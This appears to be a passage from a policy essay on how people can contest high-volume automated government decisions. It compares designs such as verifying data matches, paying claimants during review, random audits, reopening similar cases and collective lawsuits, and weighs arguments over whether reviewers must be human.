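People may value a human reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't change the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on research into procedural justice, which studies how fair people think a process is. People are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if the authority explains it clearly, lets them speak, and treats them neutrally and with respect. The paper argues that accuracy alone won't make people accept an algorithm's authority, so people also need a credible second look at the decision.

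A British survey experiment measured a related feeling, the sense of losing control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,201 people each read three short descriptions of government work on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In each description, the researchers randomly varied whether people did the work, AI did it with clear benefits, or AI did it with the same benefits but also one drawback. The drawback was that the government would become dependent on AI, or that the decisions were hard to contest or hard to understand.

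The average feeling of lost control was 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 7 when human officials did the work. It rose to 4.50 when AI was described as doing the work well, even though trust in government also rose, from 3.21 to 3.71. When the description added that AI decisions were hard to contest, the feeling of lost control reached 5.36 and trust fell below 3.21, its level for human officials.

This is good evidence that people dislike having no way to challenge an AI decision. But the other two drawbacks had almost identical effects, with an average of 5.43 for each, so participants may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general. The experiment also didn't test an option to appeal to a human, so it can't show how much of the lost control such an appeal would restore. And the participants were reading about imaginary systems, with no benefits of their own at stake.

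The Dutch parents who answered the recovery agency's survey had something at stake. Most found the staff sympathetic, but only a minority were satisfied with the final decision, so they evidently distinguished how the agency treated them from what it decided. Parents who did not reply may have been less satisfied, and the survey cannot show whether the decisions were correct.

In Michigan, people could get the right answer without feeling heard. The agency reversed thousands of findings without waiting for anyone to appeal. This kind of correction can restore someone's money without giving them a chance to tell their side. Some people probably learned of the accusation and its withdrawal at about the same time. An October 2016 letter to Mendyk with a new decision on her case came back as undeliverable.

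A sympathetic reviewer who misses mistakes could leave people worse off than a curt one who misses just as many. Suppose 100 people with wrong decisions ask for an internal review, and the reviewer corrects 40. If the reviewer is curt, half of the other 60 go on to a tribunal, which corrects 80% of their cases, or 24 more. If the reviewer is kind and gives a persuasive explanation, perhaps only a fifth of the 60 go on, and the tribunal corrects about 10. People would probably report better treatment from the kind reviewer, but about 50 of them would still have the wrong decision, compared with 36 under the curt reviewer.

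## Forms of redress for high-volume systems

Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, and 5% of them, or 50,000, wrongly cost somebody money. If individual review corrects 2% of those errors, as it did in the invented benefits agency, it corrects 1,000 and leaves 49,000. Better reviewers would help only the few people who reach them. Other designs are meant to stop errors before they take effect, make waiting less harmful, or correct mistakes that nobody has complained about.

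| Design | When it acts | Does it help people who never complain? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a data match first | Before the decision | Yes | Staff time on every match |
| Continuing payment | During review | No | Payments to people who lose |
| Automating only approvals | At the decision | Yes | Staff time on every refusal |
| Capping adverse decisions | Before the decision | Partly | Slower recovery of money |
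| Random audits | Afterwards | Only if wider repairs follow | A small team of investigators |
| Reopening similar cases | After one successful challenge | Yes | Repayments and searches of old records |
| Collective complaints | Usually afterwards | Yes, if the order covers everyone | Lawyers and long waits |

### Checking a data match before acting on it

The United States has required such a check since the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. The Act applies when agencies compare computer records to decide who qualifies for federal benefits, to recover money paid under benefit programmes, or to check federal employees' records. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) describes an early example of computer matching from 1977, when officials compared federal payrolls with welfare rolls.

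Under the statute (official text on GovInfo), an agency may not refuse, cut or stop a payment because of a match until it has independently verified the information, notified the person of its findings and of the chance to contest them, and waited for the reply period to end. That period is 30 days unless the programme has its own. If the match concerns income or assets, officials must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had the money for their own use, and when they had it.

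Those questions would have exposed several of the mistakes made elsewhere. The woman whose benefit claim failed never earned the income listed in the tax record. Robodebt's averages misstated when people earned their income. In South Africa, an official who asked whether Buhle Sibya's R1,000 was for her own use would have learned that it was for her mother's burial.

Checking matches is considerable but manageable work. If a match flags 40,000 people and each check takes an hour, 25 people could do it in a year. Still, many American states did less than the law required at first. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (1991) found that half of the states using matches in three welfare programmes had verified only some of the Social Security data they received. Twenty-six states gave estimates of the cost of the 30-day notice rule, which ranged from $20,000 to $10.4 million, and many had little support.

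By then, Congress had loosened the verification rule. Since 1990, a Data Integrity Board, a committee of an agency's senior officials, has been able to waive independent verification for some simple data about benefit payments if it is highly confident that they are accurate. The board must also normally see a cost-benefit analysis before it approves a matching programme. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that agencies had cited billions of dollars in projected savings but often lacked the data to support them, and without that data an agency can't judge whether checking a match is too expensive.

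The Act's limited coverage is a larger weakness. In 2014 GAO found that seven agencies applied the Act inconsistently and disagreed about whether simple data queries required a formal matching agreement. Ortiz lists exceptions for tax administration, law enforcement and some fraud investigations, and notes that the Act does not apply to matches with data from outside government. It would probably not cover a check like South Africa's, which uses bank account data.

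### Paying people while they wait

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City had to give welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. Continuing payments can keep a person housed during the review, although it doesn't make the review more accurate.

Suppose 10,000 people challenge a decision to stop a payment of $600 a month, and 2,000 of them are right. If each review takes three months, continuing everyone's payments during the review costs $18 million, of which $14.4 million goes to people who were not entitled to it. If the wait grows to a year, the total rises to $72 million. Continuing payments shifts most of the cost of a delay from the claimant to the agency, which gives the agency's managers a strong reason to hire reviewers.

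Continuing payments during an appeal doesn't help new applicants, who have no payments to continue. The woman with the wrong tax record was applying for the first time, so she would get nothing until she won. The agency may also reclaim the money from people who lose, which could deter cautious people with good cases. If it promises not to reclaim anything, people with weak cases have more reason to appeal, and everyone waits longer. For debts, the equivalent is to suspend collection, as Medicare did for hospitals until they had lost their second appeal.

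### Letting software approve but not refuse

Finnish Customs lets software grant a request for review, but an official must issue any refusal. An agency could apply the same rule to first decisions. Of a million claims, software might approve 800,000 immediately and pass the other 200,000 to officials. If each of those claims took half an hour, they would occupy about 63 officials for a year.

Letting software approve claims while officials decide refusals works only if the officials do more than sign, as the clinicians who reviewed WISeR denials in Texas evidently did. An official who sees only a failed income match and has 90 seconds to decide will probably refuse the claim. This arrangement also leaves mistaken approvals unchecked. If software overpays 2% of the 800,000 people it approves, 16,000 people may later be asked to repay money they have already spent.

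### Making no more adverse decisions than reviewers can handle

An agency could instead work backwards from the number of reviews it can complete:

*Most adverse decisions per year = reviews completed per year ÷ contest rate*

If a team of 40 reviewers closes 10,000 files a year and people contest 5% of adverse decisions, the team can support at most 200,000 adverse decisions a year. Robodebt at its peak would have reached that limit in ten weeks. At the 82% contest rate among West Bengal's rejected voters, the limit would fall to about 12,200.

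Medicare came closest to such a cap when officials and Congress stopped auditors from reviewing most short hospital stays, but only after the backlog had formed. The drawback of a cap is that some people keep money they should repay, at least for a while.

The formula also rewards agencies for discouraging appeals, because an agency that hides its appeal form lowers its contest rate and so raises its own limit. Lawmakers could prevent this by fixing an assumed contest rate of, say, 20%, whatever the agency reports. A cap is much better suited to debts, benefit cuts and voter deletions than to new claims. If the agency holds back a debt notice, the person keeps their money, but an applicant whose claim is left undecided goes without support.

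### A random audit and a search for the same fault

In the earlier example, 50,000 of a million decisions are wrong. Suppose an audit team draws 1,000 unchallenged decisions at random, contacts the people concerned and decides each case again. It would find about 50 errors, so the true error rate would probably be between 4% and 6.5%, or 40,000 to 65,000 wrong decisions. At three hours a case, the audit would take two people about a year. American states already re-investigate random samples of unemployment claims, including denied ones, under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement.

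The audit alone repairs 50 errors, far fewer than the 1,000 that individual review repaired. But suppose 40 of the 50 came from matches that ignored dates of birth. Then about 40,000 errors probably have the same cause. The agency can search its records for every decision that relied on a name alone, rerun the matches with dates of birth, and correct the decisions whose matches fail. If the agency finds nine-tenths of the affected people this way, it repairs 36,000 errors.

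This works only if the errors share a cause that the agency can trace. If the 50 errors have 50 different causes, the audit gives a good estimate of the damage but no way to find the other errors. Some faults leave nothing useful in the records. A South African bank can list everyone who received a deposit, but not which deposits paid for funerals, so somebody would have to ask the recipients. Robodebt's files were almost as unhelpful because they were unlabelled, and investigators had to search them by hand.

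Auditors can also share the agency's mistake. Auditors who applied the Dutch all-or-nothing reading of the childcare law would have approved thousands of ruinous demands. Outsiders who might question the rule may be unable to see it. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) points out that trade secrecy often protects AI systems from external scrutiny.

A random audit can easily miss a fault that affects a small group. If a fault affects 500 people in a million, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 39% chance of including any of them. Complaints may be a better way to find such a fault, because one well-documented case can reveal it. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) value individual challenges partly because they help uncover systemic errors. An agency that audits its decisions therefore still needs an appeal system that people can use.

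### Reopening similar cases after one successful challenge

One successful challenge can identify a systemic fault without an audit, as Deanna Amato's did for Robodebt, but the refunds came years after the first debts. Australia's new tribunal can refer such a fault to the agency responsible, but it can't make the agency correct the affected cases.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, argues that European law should require public bodies to correct mistakes for everyone affected, without waiting for each person to complain. The right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lets people see their files, receive reasons and be heard. It developed when officials decided cases slowly, so a successful challenge could often stop a mistake before it reached many people. A single choice of data or software can now wrong thousands of people at once. Complaints from all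 of them may overwhelm the courts, though perhaps nobody will complain if each person has lost only a little.

He proposes two changes, a licence and a duty to repair. An independent authority would assess and license a public body's system before the body used it, and people would have a right not to be affected by decisions from an unlicensed system. Once a public body had notice of a potential harm, it would have to suspend the system, put things right for everyone affected without waiting for claims, and report the fault to the licensing authority. Other bodies that used or shared the faulty data would have to help.

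The second proposal seems more valuable, because a licensed system can still be wrong. But "potential harm" is a very low threshold for suspension. If an agency switched off its whole benefits system after one plausible complaint, it would also stop paying people entitled to money. Suspending only refusals, cuts and debts of the disputed kind would be safer.

The duty would also need a workable definition of a similar case. Similar cases were easy to identify under Robodebt because every debt based on averaging alone had the same legal defect. This would be much harder in the Dutch benefits scandal, where two families with identical demands could have suffered very different losses. Officials could identify both families from records, but not what each had lost. Sanchez-Graells also thinks the changes would require amending the Charter, so they are unlikely to happen soon.

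### Collective complaints and the American voter database

A group can challenge a system directly, without first finding a person willing to take an individual case through every stage. A recent example concerns SAVE, a database that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs. Officials originally used it to check, one at a time, whether people born abroad qualified for certain benefits. In 2025, DHS added Social Security data and bulk searches so that states could check whole voter rolls for noncitizens.

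NHPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026) reports that states had run more than 60 million voter records through the system by April 2026. It flagged 21,000 people, only about one in 2,900, as potential noncitizens, including some citizens born abroad. If each check took an hour, 13 people could have reviewed every flag in a year, before anyone lost a vote. But the matching law's verification rule protects people in benefit programmes and does not mention voting.

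The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and several voters sued. Their complaint (League of Women Voters, 2026) also alleged that, if officials were using the new system for benefits, they had ignored the matching law's procedures. On 22 June 2026, 13 months after the system's launch, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for them. According to MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database*, the judge found breaches of privacy and social security law and set aside the entire modified system. The order therefore also protected voters who did not know about the case.

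The government had argued that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, a common obstacle for organisations. It then tried to keep the system running during its appeal. EPIC's *Federal Court Rejects Trump-Vance Administration's Bid to Pause Ruling* (2026) reports that DHS had settled a separate case by promising Florida and other states the same features that the judge later ruled unlawful, and that a Florida court ordered it to keep that promise. Sooknanan refused to pause the ruling, saying the department had created the conflict itself. *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database* (Martinez, 2026) reported in September that an appeals court had also declined to revive the system.

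That refusal mattered as much as the ruling. In South Africa, the government's appeal suspended the ruling on the relief grant, and applicants are still waiting. The American order stops new searches by setting the system aside, but it does not in itself restore citizens whom a state has already removed from a roll.

### What a right to contest should specify

None of these designs removes the need for individual challenges, because some cases will always be unusual. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest decisions alongside regulation of whole systems. They classify such rights as rules, which fix details such as deadlines and forms in advance, or standards, which leave those details to whoever later applies the standard. They also distinguish rights that provide only a procedure from those that also give the person grounds for winning.

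Applied to a disputed benefit debt, the four combinations might read as follows.

| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | You may contest this debt. | You may contest this debt if the data behind it are inaccurate. |
| Rule | You may contest this debt within 60 days, and we must answer within 60 more. | The same deadlines apply, and we must cancel the debt unless we can prove your earnings in each fortnight. |

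Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain decisions, but it sets no timetable and doesn't say what would make a challenge succeed. The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act sets a waiting period and specifies what officials must verify.

For large systems, the bottom-right option is usually best. A reviewer with thousands of files needs to know what makes a challenge succeed, and a claimant without a lawyer needs to know what to send. But precise rules achieve little on their own. Under South Africa's rules, for example, people have 90 days to appeal but cannot submit the evidence that would help them.

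The grounds on which people can challenge a decision therefore matter most. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that a system's operator should have to show that a decision was fair, whereas Robodebt put the burden of proof on the people challenging it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends letting people present relevant facts that the software never considered. If a statute promises help on grounds of medical necessity, a claimant, such as an older Australian with evening confusion, should be able to prove that need with evidence the program's questions do not cover.

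### Whether the reviewer has to be human

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, disputes the assumption in most laws on automated decisions that a person must do the review. He accepts that many government algorithms are badly flawed, but would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" than to a human one. The tool making that decision must at least avoid flawed training data and meet the common standards of its industry. It should also respect privacy, equality and due process.

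His main argument is that review can increase the total number of errors. Suppose 10,000 people appeal, and 2,000 of the decisions they challenge are wrong. A reviewer corrects 1,600 of those but also overturns a quarter of the 8,000 correct decisions. This creates 2,000 new errors, so there are 400 more errors than before. With 1,600 corrections, review reduces the total only if the reviewer overturns fewer than one in five of the correct decisions.

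Huq cites studies in which probation officers made risk assessments less accurate by overriding them. He also notes that differences between American federal judges' sentences grew sharply after the Supreme Court gave the judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines in 2005.

In a shorter essay, Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq also objects to individual appeals on grounds of fairness. When the International Baccalaureate cancelled exams in 2020, it estimated the grades of 175,000 students partly from data about their schools. Under individual appeals, wealthy families would probably have challenged more grades, including correct ones, while errors in other students' grades went uncorrected. Huq would therefore rely on compulsory audits or an ombudsman. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports him, while noting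 that he accepts that machines may do some tasks worse than people.

The evidence on overrides is strong for predictions, such as whether someone will commit another crime. It applies much less to whether a tax record belongs to the right woman, which a reviewer can check against her payslips. Some errors also do more harm than others. If a wrong refusal does twice as much damage as a wrong award, the reviewer in the example has done more good than harm, despite the 400 extra errors.

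Huq is also sceptical of a narrower right, under which only people close to the software's threshold could appeal. It would work badly in cases of mistaken identity. The stranger's salary, wrongly attributed to the woman, could put her far above the income limit. The system would then treat her refusal as one of its safest, and she would have no right to appeal.

The bigger problem with Huq's alternative is that it may not help people whom a good system has wronged. A tool that makes a million decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong may well be better than any human office, but it still wrongs 10,000 people a year. An audit could confirm that the tool meets its standard without helping any of them. The right Huq proposes would have been very effective against Robodebt, but it works best as an addition to individual review.

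Another reply is that people deserve a human decision even if it is no more accurate. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) says that, in all but the most trivial or routine cases, due process should include a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a person, reasons for it and an appeal. It draws on the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who think that anyone who judges should be someone who could also be judged. For example, an official can imagine losing the money for next month's rent because he could lose it too.

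The same chapter also argues that somebody has to take responsibility for a serious decision, and that people who merely collect information for a machine do not. It raises the concern that governments will pay people to give up their right to appeal. In its example, a disabled person receives an extra $20 a month in return for letting software end the benefit without appeal. People who need the $20 most would be the most likely to accept.

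These arguments are persuasive when the software would refuse someone something or take it away, but much weaker when it would correct a mistake. If a second match using dates of birth shows that the woman never earned the money, it would be perverse to make her wait three months for a person to tell her so. Some people may also prefer a machine. Huq tentatively suggests that an automated service could spare welfare claimants some of the stigma of dealing with officials.

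So software can sometimes do the second review, but a person should usually make the final refusal. The Finnish Customs rule achieves this with fairly little staff time, since people handle only the requests that software cannot grant. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers three criteria for deciding how much care each remaining case needs: how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain the result is and how much harm a mistake would do. A late-filing penalty of a few euros might need only a brief review, whereas stopping a family's only income would justify a hearing.

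### AI-written appeals and AI-assisted reviewers

Chatbots make these choices more urgent. British councils report more parking appeals and much longer complaints, although they don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. If easier drafting raised the invented agency's contest rate from 5% to 10%, it would receive 20,000 requests a year instead of 10,000. If longer letters also cut the number of files each reviewer could close in a year from 250 to 200, the 40 reviewers would finish 8,000, leaving 12,000 people waiting at the end of the first year.

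More appeals should also mean more corrected mistakes. If the share of wronged people who appeal doubles from 10% to 20%, and reviewers still correct a fifth of the errors appealed, individual review corrects 4% of all errors instead of 2%. Banning AI-written appeals would mostly exclude people who find official letters hard to write. A short form that asks for the disputed fact and the evidence would save reviewers more time than a ban, because answers such as a date of birth stay short even when a chatbot writes them.

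AI can also speed up the reviewers. If it sorted and summarised files well enough for each reviewer to close 375 a year, the agency would finish 15,000. That is a large improvement, but the queue would still grow by 5,000 a year.

However, a tool that speeds up review does not necessarily improve it. A summary might leave out the one sentence in which the woman says that another person has her name, and a reviewer who reads only the summary would miss it. If the tool also recommends a result, the reviewer may follow the recommendation when it fits a first impression, as Dutch police officers did with crime predictions. Before relying on the tool, the agency should give files with known errors to reviewers with and without it and compare the results.

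Using software to sort appeals is safer than using it to recommend decisions, and potentially more valuable. A reviewer who sees two appeals about mistaken identity in a month may not notice a pattern. Software that groups all of the agency's appeals by the fact in dispute could show a manager that 300 people have made the same complaint, and the agency could then correct the match for everyone.
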